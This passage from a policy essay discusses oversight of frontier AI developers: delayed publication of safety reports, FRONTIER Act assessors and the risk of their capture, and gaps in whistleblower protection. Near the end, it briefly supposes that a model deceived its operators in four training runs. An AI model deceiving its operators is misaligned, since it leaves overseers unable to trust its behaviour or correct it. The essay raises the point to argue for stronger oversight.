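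Publishing each report after a fixed delay would let outsiders eventually judge both the developer and the officials who read it. One proposal would end heightened confidentiality for some bank records after 25 years, but that is far too long for AI, where an unreleased model may be obsolete within two. The delay should be long enough for the developer to fix the problem and short enough that the responsible officials are still in office. Companies could reasonably object that their lawyers would write every report with future readers in mind, so the most sensitive technical details might need to stay secret for longer.

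**Outside audit.** The FRONTIER Act's assessors would create a written record that a captured official would have to ignore, and state attorneys general could also receive it. But each developer would choose its own assessor, giving the assessor a reason to keep its client happy. To counter that pressure, the bill requires assessors to disclose their funding. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence after finding that a model it verified is inadequately safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Assessors might respond by flagging every small doubt, much as banks report too many transactions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report each year on the assessors' independence. The bill does not require it to check what the Under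 Secretary did with their findings, though that would test for capture more directly.

Staff can tell officials when a company's report leaves something out. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary would not have to review those reports, and the bill does not protect employees from dismissal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft, had listed whistleblower protections in its contents. California's protections might survive the new federal law, which would displace state rules on what developers disclose but not on how they treat their staff. However, California's protections cover few employees.

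Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting both contractors and people who report a risk in good faith even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer who reported the four bad runs would need the second protection, since building a model that deceives its operators is not in itself illegal. Some employees will be mistaken or have a grievance, but an agency with the power to inspect could compare their accounts with the logs.
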